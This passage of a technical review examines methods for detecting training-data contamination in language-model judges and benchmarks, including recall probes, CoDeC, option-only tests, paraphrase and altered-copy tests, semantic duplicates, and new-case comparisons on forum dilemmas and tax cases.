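OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. That seems right, but the audit gives no count of strong cases, so it is unclear how much of the scores came from memory. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete patch there. This suggests that the procedure doesn't find heavy contamination in every benchmark, although patches for harder problems may also be harder to recall. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro and asks for more privately written benchmarks.

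### Asking a judge for the gold verdict

An experimenter could use the same method on a reconstruction judge by giving it only the title of the thread about the lamp and asking how the forum voted. But a verdict has very few possible values, so the judge could guess correctly without remembering the thread.

The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely the answer is with memory than without it. A judge that remembers the vote will name it nearly every time. A judge that guesses at random between two verdicts is right half the time, so a correct answer is only about twice as likely with memory. If a judge without memory always says "not at fault", a correct "not at fault" is just as likely without memory, and only a correct "at fault" would point to memory.

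Suppose the experimenter initially puts the chance that the judge remembers the case at 20%. If a judge that doesn't remember it would guess by coin flip, a correct verdict should raise this chance to 33%. If such a judge would always say "not at fault", a correct "not at fault" should leave it at 20%. If the judge recites a patch that a model without memory of it would have one chance in a million of producing, the chance would rise from 20% to above 99.99%.

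Repeated questioning makes a correct verdict worthless as evidence of recall. A judge that guesses at random between two verdicts on each of 15 turns will name the right one at least once 99.997% of the time, so only the first answer should count. It also helps to ask for something with many possible values, such as the next sentence of the post or the exact number of votes. Some questions should be about threads that don't exist, to show how often the judge makes up an answer.

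Many verdicts together can help show whether a judge remembers the answers, even when a single verdict can't, provided the prompts contain few clues to the outcome. Windisch's test came close to meeting this condition by giving models only the DOI. The models scored about 5 to 9 points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer, which could reflect memory of some of the trials. A forum title such as "My flatmate broke my lamp and won't pay" would be a much poorer prompt, because a judge can guess the verdict from it.

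Mislabelled items offer another way to test for recall. If an annotator clicked the wrong button and a judge gives that wrong label without seeing the rationale, skill is an unlikely explanation. The test requires accidental errors like this one because models often make the same mistake independently when the case itself is misleading, as Kim and colleagues found.

Even a clear success in a recall probe doesn't show that the memory affects the judge's verdicts. Fifteen turns and a prefilled reply may bring out a memory that plays no role when the judge reads a rationale in an ordinary prompt. Conversely, a judge might lean towards a remembered verdict without being able to recite anything from the thread. A more relevant probe would give the judge the rationale with the verdict masked, and ask which thread it comes from and how the vote went.

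### CoDeC and familiarity with a dataset

Statistical detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, without requiring it to recite anything. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) presents one called CoDeC, which tests whether a model predicts an item better when first given another item from the same dataset.

They compare the model to a mathematician preparing for an olympiad. Reading one olympiad problem teaches a newcomer a lot, such as how difficult the problems are and that every assumption in them is needed, but it teaches nothing new to someone who has practised on all the past papers. In a language model, the extra example may also disturb a memorised sequence of words and make the prediction worse.

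For each item x, CoDeC calculates

Δ(x) = log p(x | another item) − log p(x)

where log p is the average log-probability per token. The contamination score is the proportion of items that the model predicts less well with the example:

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. Given one dataset that a model was trained on and one that it had not seen, CoDeC gave the training dataset the higher score 99.9% of the time. The best of three older methods did so 89.6% of the time.

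These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The training datasets were sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, a meeting transcript and a log file, so part of the difference could come from the type of text. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because they hold the dataset constant. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a chosen dataset, the score on that dataset rose above 90% every time.

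CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text. After fine-tuning on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, a model also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that it had *not* seen. Similarly, a judge that had read thousands of other posts from the same forum would probably score high on a thread that was new to it. Zawalski and colleagues themselves say that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data.

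The score also doesn't measure whether a judge has seen the labels. The recommended method is to calculate it from the question text alone, because added words such as "Answer:" distort it. A judge could therefore know the posts well without knowing how people voted.

They treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence, and advise comparing several models on the same dataset. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, shows why comparison is needed. It scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for conversation and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text, and its predictions got worse even when the example was identical to the item. Anyone who had tested only this model on a single dataset would have concluded that it was heavily contaminated.

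A low score doesn't fully rule out contamination either. A model with 253 billion parameters scored below 20% on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to larger models relying less on memorisation, but they could only check the method against known training data for models of up to 56 billion parameters. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which some providers of commercial models don't make available. Repeated sampling can be used to estimate them, but it makes the score noisier.

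### Testing with the answer options alone

Option-only testing removes the question from a multiple-choice item and asks the model to pick the correct option. *Artifacts or Abduction* concluded that memorisation could not explain why models succeed at this. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, concluded the opposite after testing 17 open models on six benchmarks.

Some of the scores were high. Qwen2-72B chose the right option on 48.8% of MMLU items without seeing the question, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a short text, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it.

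Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't just favouring a certain letter. Cao and colleagues then kept each correct answer and replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's MMLU score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They infer that models may have memorised the original combination of options. But the original options also help a model guess the question, and losing three of them could also explain the drop.

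To test contamination directly, they trained models on 15 subjects from a benchmark and compared these with 15 subjects that they had left out. The table gives accuracy without the question, before and after training:

| Model and benchmark | Subjects used in training | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CMMLU (a Chinese equivalent) | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

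Contamination can clearly produce high option-only scores, but this doesn't establish Cao and colleagues' claim that it is the primary cause in the released models. The two groups also contained different subjects, so a model that learned a clue peculiar to law questions, for example, would improve only in the group with law. The disagreement with *Artifacts or Abduction* is unresolved.

Cao and colleagues turned the test into a detector called OPD, which shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the right answer at least T times. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items, then tested OPD on those items and 5,000 MMLU items that they treated as clean. With T = 2, OPD found 84.7% of the contaminated items, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were contaminated. These figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the clean items, which is what random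 guessing would produce. With T = 4, the implied share of clean items flagged falls to about 5%, but OPD found only 58.3% of the contaminated items. Because the contaminated and clean items came from different benchmarks, OPD may partly have been distinguishing HellaSwag from MMLU.

The method does not work for verdicts such as "at fault" and "not at fault", because those options are the same for every case and there is no combination to recognise. It is important for reconstruction tests on multiple-choice benchmarks. If the experimenter hides the question but lists the options, the judge receives an option-only prompt with a rationale attached. Qwen2-72B could have named nearly half of the MMLU gold labels from that prompt without reading the rationale, so the baseline has to list the options as well.

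### Detection in reasoning models

Contamination seems to be harder to detect in the many recent models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested whether ten existing detectors could distinguish that half from the other. This comparison is stricter than the one with HellaSwag and MMLU, because the seen and unseen questions come from the same benchmark.

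When the contamination happened early, while the model was still learning to reason, some detectors could find it at first. Most became less accurate after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for correct answers, even though the inflated benchmark scores largely remained. When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated finished reasoning models as the last step, using questions with worked solutions, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, although one model's average score had risen by almost 12 points.

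The reason appears to be that the models also became more confident on the unseen half. They had learned something general about solving such problems, while the detectors depend on a difference between seen and unseen text. The ten detectors did not include CoDeC or option-only testing. CoDeC responds to familiarity with a type of text, so it might still detect that a model knows the benchmark, but it could hardly separate the two halves. Its failure on GPT-OSS is another reason for caution with reasoning models.

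A negative result from these detectors therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model used as the judge is uncontaminated. The no-rationale baseline will still reflect the judge's raised accuracy. But if training on some cases improves the judge's answers to similar ones, remembering becomes hard to distinguish from solving, even in principle.

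## Reworded and altered items: what a paraphrase test can and cannot show

Rewording an item lets an experimenter test for memorisation using only the judge's answers, without access to its training data or token probabilities. The judge names the verdict without seeing the rationale, first on the original item and then on a paraphrase with the same correct answer. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), a model that memorised the published text should do better on the original, while a model that has the skill should do equally well on both. Each item serves as its own control, so a more capable judge doesn't look more contaminated just because it is right more often.

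If accuracy falls on the paraphrases, the judge was relying on the wording in some way, but not necessarily on memory. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail a paraphrase after answering the original correctly, and that in many other cases they do the reverse. Memory of the original can't explain a success that appears only after rewording, so an experimenter should count changes in both directions. If a judge loses 14 correct answers and gains 12, it is probably just sensitive to wording. If it gains only 2, memory is a better explanation.

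If a judge model's accuracy holds when the items are reworded, it may have solved them, or it may have learned to link their meaning to their answers. For example, a judge that has memorised a forum's verdict on a quarrel over a broken lamp might reproduce that verdict however the quarrel is retold. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs an altered copy of each item that keeps the structure but changes a fact so that a different answer is correct. A judge that solves the case will usually get the altered copy right, while one that repeats the memorised answer will get it wrong.

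### Completing a question from its first words

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how much evidence of contamination rewording can hide. They tested Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model's developers say they used in training. The model received the first 40% of each question and produced 16 completions. At least one completion had the right answer for 39.8% of the questions in their original wording, but for only 17.6% of the paraphrased ones. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 38.6% and 19.1%.

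The first 40% of a question usually lacks some of the numbers needed for the answer. One question begins "Jack has a stack of books that is 12 inches thick." The number of pages to an inch and the number of books come later, so the model has to recall them or guess. With 16 attempts, some guesses will succeed, and Lan and colleagues don't report the same test on questions the model had never seen. But lucky guesses should be about equally common for both wordings, so they can't easily explain a 22-point difference.

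A related test gives a model the opening of a problem and checks whether its completion matches the true ending. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this test goes wrong, using seven models and 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026 that most of the models could not have seen. Given 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the ending exactly in 8.6% of cases, because many of these problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n". They never did so when given 40% or 60%. A 40% opening is therefore a fairly cautious choice, although Anand took a single completion from each model rather than the best of 16.

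The test also seems to miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models and, after discounting endings that unrelated models could also predict, found signs of recall on only 0.8% and 1.6% of the problems. The fine-tuned models may still benefit from what the original models learned, but this experiment can't confirm it.

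### Answering without reasoning

Lan and colleagues designed the Zero-CoT Probe for models that have learned the answer independently of the wording. It makes the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). They prefill an open model's reply with "The final answer is" and ask a commercial model for only the answer.

They suppress the reasoning because it hides the effect of memory. When Qwen2.5-Math could reason, it hardly needed memory. It solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K questions, 94.6% of the paraphrases and 96.2% of the altered copies.

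A right answer without written reasoning is still not proof of memory, since a model may be able to do some of the arithmetic internally. The altered copies are there to measure this ability. The question about the stack of books has these versions:

| Version | Facts | Average pages per book |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack, 6 books, 12 inches thick, 80 pages to the inch | 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 |
| Paraphrase | Maria, 6 volumes, 12 inches thick, 80 pages to the inch | 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 |
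| Altered copy | Emily, 5 notebooks, 15 inches thick, 90 pages to the inch | 15 × 90 / 5 = 270 |

A model that has linked this kind of story to the answer 160 gets the first two right and the third wrong. One language model wrote the altered copies, with instructions to keep the numbers similar in size and the solution method unchanged. Two others checked each copy, and the experimenters kept it only if both agreed that the answer was correct.

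They tested two models on training questions from GSM8K and MATH, which the developers of both models say they used. The table gives accuracy without reasoning:

| Model and dataset | Original | Paraphrase | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |

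If the altered copies measure skill, the extra points on the originals come from memory. For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, that is 12.4 points, of which rewording removed 3.8. Across the four rows, rewording removed between 29% and 43% of the extra points, so a paraphrase test would have detected a problem here but missed more than half of it.

This calculation assumes that the altered copies are no harder than the originals. Lan and colleagues argue that they aren't, because the model did equally well on both when it could reason. That is weak support, because almost any question is easy for a model that scores 96%, and 15 × 90 / 5 may still be harder than 12 × 80 / 6 to do without writing out the steps. GSM1K, a newer set of similar problems that neither model had seen, provides better support. Qwen2.5-Math scored 23.5% on the original GSM1K questions and 22.0% on altered copies, and DeepSeek-Math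 scored 16.0% and 21.5%, so the altered copies were clearly not much harder. The paper reports a sample of 500 questions, but a score of 21.5% is impossible with 500, and all the accuracies would fit a sample of 200. A sample of 200 could miss a difference in difficulty of a few points.

### Training on paraphrases alone

The most relevant experiment for a judge that has read retellings of a case is one in which the model trained only on paraphrases. Lan and colleagues split a dataset in half, wrote six paraphrases of every question in one half and fine-tuned a model on these with worked solutions. They then tested it on the original questions, again without reasoning:

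| Model | Half used in training: original | Half used in training: altered copy | Other half: original | Other half: altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, competition mathematics | 26.1% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science, business and finance | 24.8% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 14.4% |

Both models had a clear advantage on the original questions in the first half, although they had never trained on that wording. They must have connected the questions' content to the answers. A paraphrase test could easily have missed this, because the original wording was another unfamiliar version of the question to the models.

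Probe results for commercial models are less clear. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 questions and 32.9% on altered copies, while GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered the newer model's training data more thoroughly. Or GPT-5.1 may have memorized some answers that the probe didn't bring out.

These experiments test whether training on an item improves a model's answers when it has no explanation to read. They don't test whether a model given a rationale would still rely on the answer it remembers.

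### How to read the contamination confidence score

Lan and colleagues summarise the comparison in a number between 0.5 and 1. They first calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between originals and altered copies if the model were not contaminated. From this they derive

BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p ≤ 1/e, and BF = 1 otherwise

Contamination confidence = BF / (BF + 1)

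The Bayes factor (BF) is how many times more likely the result is with contamination than without it. A p-value of 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 8 and a confidence of 0.89, while a p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. On the GSM8K and MATH training questions, every confidence score based on accuracy was above 0.95, even for the paraphrases. On GSM1K, they were all 0.5.

The figure of 0.89 is an upper bound on the probability of contamination. It uses the largest Bayes factor that the p-value could support and assumes a 50% chance of contamination before the test. If the experimenter had put that chance at 20%, the same result would raise it to at most 67%.

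The score can't go below 0.5 either. DeepSeek-Math did worse on the original GSM1K questions than on the altered copies, which is some evidence against contamination, but its score was still 0.5.

The score mostly measures how strong the evidence of contamination is, which depends on the number of questions, although Lan and colleagues also present it as a measure of severity. In one of their tests, accuracy was 28% on the originals and 18% on the altered copies with both 50 and 100 questions, but the confidence rose from 0.578 with 50 questions to 0.794 with 100. The gap in accuracy is a better measure of how much memory adds to a judge's baseline. Their results suggest that establishing a gap of 8 to 10 points takes 200 to 500 items from answers alone, or about 100 if token probabilities are available.

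### Semantic duplicates in training data

Lan and colleagues planted their paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for paraphrases that were in training data without having been planted. They call texts that express the same content as a test item in different words semantic duplicates.

They searched 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its fine-tuning data. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. Another language model then checked the 100 closest matches for each test item.

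Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 77.5% of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. Some of these duplicates overlapped only partly with the item. The MBPP result isn't very surprising, because many people will independently write an exercise about, say, sorting a list. The researchers also found exact copies of 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, which Olmo 3's developers had used to evaluate the model.

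A semantic duplicate of a forum post will usually be a retelling, such as an article about the thread, because two people are unlikely to come up with the same quarrel independently. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that these retellings can still point to the answer after a developer has removed the original post.

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. One benchmark, MuSR, is close to a verdict task, because the model reads a murder mystery and says which of two suspects did it. The duplicates of these mysteries were new stories built from the same clues with the same culprit. The table shows accuracy on the half used in training and on the other half, in that order:

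| Benchmark | Before training | After training on exact copies | After training on semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 85.8%, 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 39.2%, 36.2% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% |

On MuSR the model improved just as much on mysteries it hadn't seen, so it can't simply have remembered the culprits. It had learned something about how MuSR mysteries work, but it hadn't become better at solving mysteries in general, since its score on another set of mysteries barely changed.

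Models remembered particular items in a more realistic experiment, in which semantic duplicates made up only 5% of 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in another form and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% for a model trained without the duplicates. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 65.6%, 52.0% and 53.6%. Both models did at least 12 points better on the half with duplicates in training, but each half contained only 125 mysteries, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

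The first MuSR result also points to a limit of altered copies. A judge that has learned how a forum's members tend to vote will do well on original posts, paraphrases and altered copies, so comparing its scores on them won't reveal what it learned.

### Testing 20 ways to rewrite a benchmark

Benchmark designers often reword items, hoping that contaminated models will no longer benefit. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks and ten open models. They chose models that had passed three contamination checks, then contaminated them by fine-tuning them on the original questions.

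Write M for the clean model and M′ for the contaminated one, D for the original benchmark and D′ for the rewritten one. Sun and colleagues use two measures:

Fidelity = share of questions on which M is right on both D and D′, or wrong on both

Resistance = share of questions in D′ on which M and M′ are both right, or both wrong

A rewrite has high fidelity if the new questions still test what the originals tested, and high resistance if training on the originals makes little difference to a model's answers to the new ones. It needs both, because replacing mathematics questions with history questions would give high resistance without testing mathematics.

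These are the results on MMLU after the heavier of two doses of contamination, three rounds of training on nothing but the benchmark:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Options in a different order | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Six changes combined, including new context and extra wrong options | 0.686 | 0.889 |
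| New question that asks for analysis of the same topic | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Contamination changed the result on 14.8% of the original questions and still changed it on 14.1% after synonym replacement. Combining six changes reduced this only to 11.1%. None of the 16 methods meant to keep the meaning did significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks. Equal performance on light paraphrases and originals is therefore very weak evidence that a judge hasn't memorised the originals.

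According to the fidelity figures, synonyms alone changed a clean model's result on 6.5% of the questions, and reordering the options changed it on 18.6%. An experimenter should expect changes of this size in a paraphrase test even without contamination.

Some rewrites also made the recorded answer wrong. One added an introduction about elections in the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", so the original answer no longer applied. Another method turned a question about the products of a chemical reaction into a much harder one that compared the reaction with others. High resistance in such cases may only mean that the new question is barely related to the old one.

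Results on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, are particularly relevant to forum verdicts, because a model can't work out the answers from general knowledge. Resistance stayed at 0.597 when the questions were translated into Chinese and back, but rose to 0.959 when they were left in Chinese. The contaminated models apparently couldn't use in Chinese what they had memorised in English, though some of these fairly small models may just have had poor Chinese. Asking a judge model about a case in another language could therefore be a useful extra check, but not a dependable one, because the same translation had almost no effect on resistance on MMLU.

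### Rewritten dilemmas from a forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied rewriting to real verdict data. It compares the moral judgments of language models with those of people, using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where members say whether the poster is in the wrong. Language models train on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might repeat what it had read there.

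They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o-mini retold each one as a neutral story in the third person, without the forum's usual phrases. They then asked the same model three times whether each story seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the ones for which it never said yes. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

So for about 93% of the posts, removing the forum's language did not stop the model from suspecting the source. This is evidence about whether the model can identify the source, not whether it remembers particular threads. According to Russo and colleagues, the posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, so GPT-4o-mini could hardly have remembered them and must have recognised the type of story. It might also have said yes to many dilemmas from other places. Testing it on dilemmas from an advice column, for example, would have shown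 how often.

Passing the filter is also weak evidence about any single post. If the model had a 58% chance of answering yes each time, independently, 7.2% of the posts would pass by luck. A different judge might recognise posts that GPT-4o-mini missed, so in a reconstruction test it would be better to run the filter on the judge itself.

The filter also changes the sample, because stories that don't resemble a typical post are more likely to pass, and these may have different verdicts. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 posts have the verdict "not at fault", and that 6% of these pass compared with 10% of the others. The new sample has 420 cases of "not at fault" and 300 of "at fault". A judge that always outputs "not at fault" now scores 58% instead of 70%, and an experimenter could mistake this drop for the effect of removing memory. To avoid this, the experimenter can give the judge the original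 wording of the same 720 posts and compare the two scores.

Rewriting can also obscure what people voted on. In one published example, a supervisor disciplines her younger sister, a 16-year-old cashier, for a mistake the cashier didn't know she had made. Russo and colleagues asked the models whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable. The retelling doesn't say which sister wrote the post, so a model might judge the supervisor when the forum had judged the cashier. Scores may then fall after rewriting for reasons unrelated to memory.

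### Changing one fact in a dilemma

An altered copy avoids part of this problem, because it can keep nearly all of the original text. Here is an invented post in three versions:

| Version | Text | Verdict on Nina or Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nina took a lamp from her flatmate's room without asking and dropped it. The lamp belonged to the flatmate. Nina refuses to pay for a new one. | At fault |
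| Paraphrase | Omar helped himself to a reading light that his housemate owned and kept in her bedroom. It slipped out of his hands and broke, and he won't replace it. | At fault |
| Altered copy | Nina took a lamp from her flatmate's room without asking and dropped it. The lamp belonged to Nina. Nina refuses to pay for a new one. | Not at fault |

Nina owned the lamp, so she has no reason to pay her flatmate for it. A judge that weighs the facts should see this, but one that has memorised the vote may still answer "at fault". Lan and colleagues also changed the names and wording in their altered copies, which makes those copies a good measure of skill without memory. This item repeats the original almost word for word, so anything the judge remembers will push it towards the wrong verdict.

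A judge could also answer "at fault" because it read carelessly, or because it always gives that verdict. To control for habit, the experimenter can change half of the cases from "at fault" to "not at fault" and the other half the other way. To control for careless reading, they can write new dilemmas, keep them private, and alter them the same way. If the judge keeps the old verdict on 30% of the altered public cases and 12% of the altered private ones, and the two sets are equally difficult, the extra 18 percentage points probably come from memory.

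Someone also has to decide the correct verdict for each altered copy. In mathematics a new answer follows from the new numbers, but the forum never voted on whether Nina is at fault for breaking her own lamp. Several people would have to judge both versions, and the experimenter would keep only the pairs on which they clearly agree. This excludes the most disputed cases, where a judge model has the least information besides its memory on which to base a verdict. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends templates with variable details, which would at least make it easier to produce enough pairs.

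Before altered cases can be used in a reconstruction test, the system under test has to read them and write new rationales, because a rationale written for the original post would contradict the new facts.

The no-rationale baseline should allow the judge the same amount of reasoning as the main test. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a model can store an answer without using it, and Qwen2.5-Math hardly needed its stored answers once it could reason. A judge cannot calculate the answer to a moral dilemma instead of remembering the vote, so reasoning may reduce the effect of memory much less. An experimenter can test this by running the original and altered cases with and without reasoning.

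## New cases: recent posts, synthetic statutes and private test sets

If a case didn't exist when developers collected a judge model's training data, the model can't have memorised the verdict. New cases are therefore the cleanest check on memorisation, since the model may still recognise paraphrases or altered copies of public cases. If a judge predicts 78% of verdicts correctly on public cases without reading a rationale, but only 70% on new ones, memorisation may explain the 8-point difference.

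A judge model that has memorized none of the public cases could still score lower on new ones if the new ones are harder. Suppose it gives the correct verdict in 90% of cases where one person is clearly to blame and in 50% of the others. If 70% of the public cases are clear, it scores 78% on them. If only half of the new cases are clear, it scores 70%. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless the new cases match the public ones in difficulty, topic and mix of verdicts.

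*Excess Separability* sets a strict standard for such a match. Without contamination, someone who sees only the text of an item should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Dividing a single pool of cases at random meets this standard exactly. Collecting the second set later usually doesn't, because topics and vocabulary change. The paper cites work by Das and colleagues, who found that in several popular tests for training data, a simple classifier could tell old texts from new ones without using the language model.

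### A quiz on tax cases

SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment) is a public dataset from 2020 of short tax cases and the statutes that apply to them. In 276 items, a model decides whether a claim about the case follows from the statutes or contradicts them. In another 100, it calculates the tax. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues first tested whether language models recognised SARA, and then built new versions of it.

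Their contamination quiz uses the method of *Data Contamination Quiz*. The model sees four nearly identical texts and has to pick the one that exactly matches an item in SARA, or answer "none". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reworded texts by replacing a few ordinary words, for example changing "no other taxpayer" to "no additional taxpayer".

A model that likes to answer "A" would look contaminated whenever the original happened to be in position A. The experimenters correct for this in two stages. First, all four texts are reworded versions, so the right answer is always "none" and any other choice reveals which positions the model prefers. Then they put the original in a position that the model had chosen less often than chance. The contamination level is

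κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picked that position when the original was absent. If a model chose position D 5% of the time in the first stage and 60% of the time once the original was there, κ would be (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 58%. The experimenters repeat this for each unpopular position and report the lowest and highest values.

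Gemini 3 Pro had the highest level, 90.5–92.0%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 24.5–29.0%. The reworded texts keep the original answer, so all four options end with the same label, and a model can pick the correct option without being able to recall the label. Gemini's result therefore doesn't mean that it remembered nine-tenths of the gold labels.

A model might also pick out the original without having seen it. Each reworded text changes different words, so the original tends to have the most in common with the other options, and it may sound more natural. Kordjamshidi and colleagues told Claude to use only substitutes that would be plausible in tax law, which should help, but correcting for position doesn't remove differences in style. More capable models would probably be better at guessing from these clues, and they did generally get higher contamination levels. Giving the same quiz on newly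 written tax cases would show how often a model can pick out an original it has never seen.

### Synthetic cases and statutes

An expert normally has to work out the answers to new legal cases. SARA avoids this because it comes with its statutes and cases already translated into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. If someone changes a salary in both the text and the program, the program calculates the new tax.

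Kordjamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to change numbers in the cases by up to 30%, numbers in the statutes, or both. To make false claims about the new cases, they shifted the correct tax by about 1–5%. They checked the new rules by hand, along with some of the cases. The results are accuracies on 100 cases whose claims depend on numbers:

| Model | Contamination level | Original | New case numbers | New statute numbers | Both new |
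|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82.0% | 95% | 86% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63.0% | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

They conclude that contamination substantially inflates the scores on SARA. The two models with the lowest contamination levels didn't lose accuracy on the new versions, which fits that conclusion. But among the other models, the size of the drop is barely related to the contamination level. Sonnet 4.5 lost 14 points when the case numbers changed, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 13.

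World knowledge could explain part of the fall when the statutes change. A model trained on the real tax code may apply a real threshold instead of the invented one, even if SARA was not in its training data. The prompt included an instruction to follow the given statutes even where they differed from the model's own knowledge, but judges in the swapped-reference experiment often failed to follow a similar instruction. World knowledge doesn't explain the equal fall in accuracy when the case numbers changed and the statutes stayed the same.

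The main alternative to contamination as an explanation is that the changed items are harder. Changing a salary by an odd percentage may make the arithmetic less convenient, and a false claim only 1% away from the truth is hard to reject without an exact calculation. Nine of the twelve models tested scored at least 95% on the original claims, and all nine fell to between 83% and 86% with either change. Their scores could be so similar because they all got the same hard items wrong.

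Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested a method in which the language model only translates the case into Prolog and the program works out the answer. Accuracy averaged about 94% with both the original and the new numbers in the cases. This is good evidence that the new case texts agree with their recorded answers. But it can't show that the new cases are as difficult as the originals, because a program does awkward arithmetic as reliably as easy arithmetic.

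GPT-4o's score held steady at 80%, but when it had to calculate the tax itself, it got the exact amount in only about 10% of SARA's numerical cases. It may have judged many of the claims without working out the amounts, perhaps by favouring one of the two answers. Without knowing the share of true claims in each version, we can't tell whether the stable score reflects an uncontaminated model or a habit of favouring one answer.

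### The usual verdict on recent posts

The simplest way to get new cases is to collect recent ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the same forum that Russo and colleagues used. All the posts date from January to March 2025, to reduce overlap with known training data. The dates were a precaution, since the study tested how easily a model's verdict changes when someone edits the post or the prompt.

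Four models gave each post one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information. Overall, 55.6% of the models' verdicts blamed the other party. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the forum's votes as leaning the same way.

These figures give an idea of how well a judge could reconstruct the models' verdicts without reading any rationale or remembering any post:

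| Judge without a rationale | Expected match with a model's verdict |
|---|---|
| Guesses among the five verdicts | 20% |
| Always blames the other party | 55.6% |
| Reads the post and gives its own verdict | about 71% |

The last figure is the average agreement between pairs of the four models, which ranged from 63.4% to 77.3%. A judge that scored 85% with the rationales would be 65 points better than guessing, but its reconstruction gain would be only about 14 points. The no-rationale baseline is therefore as necessary with new posts as with old ones.

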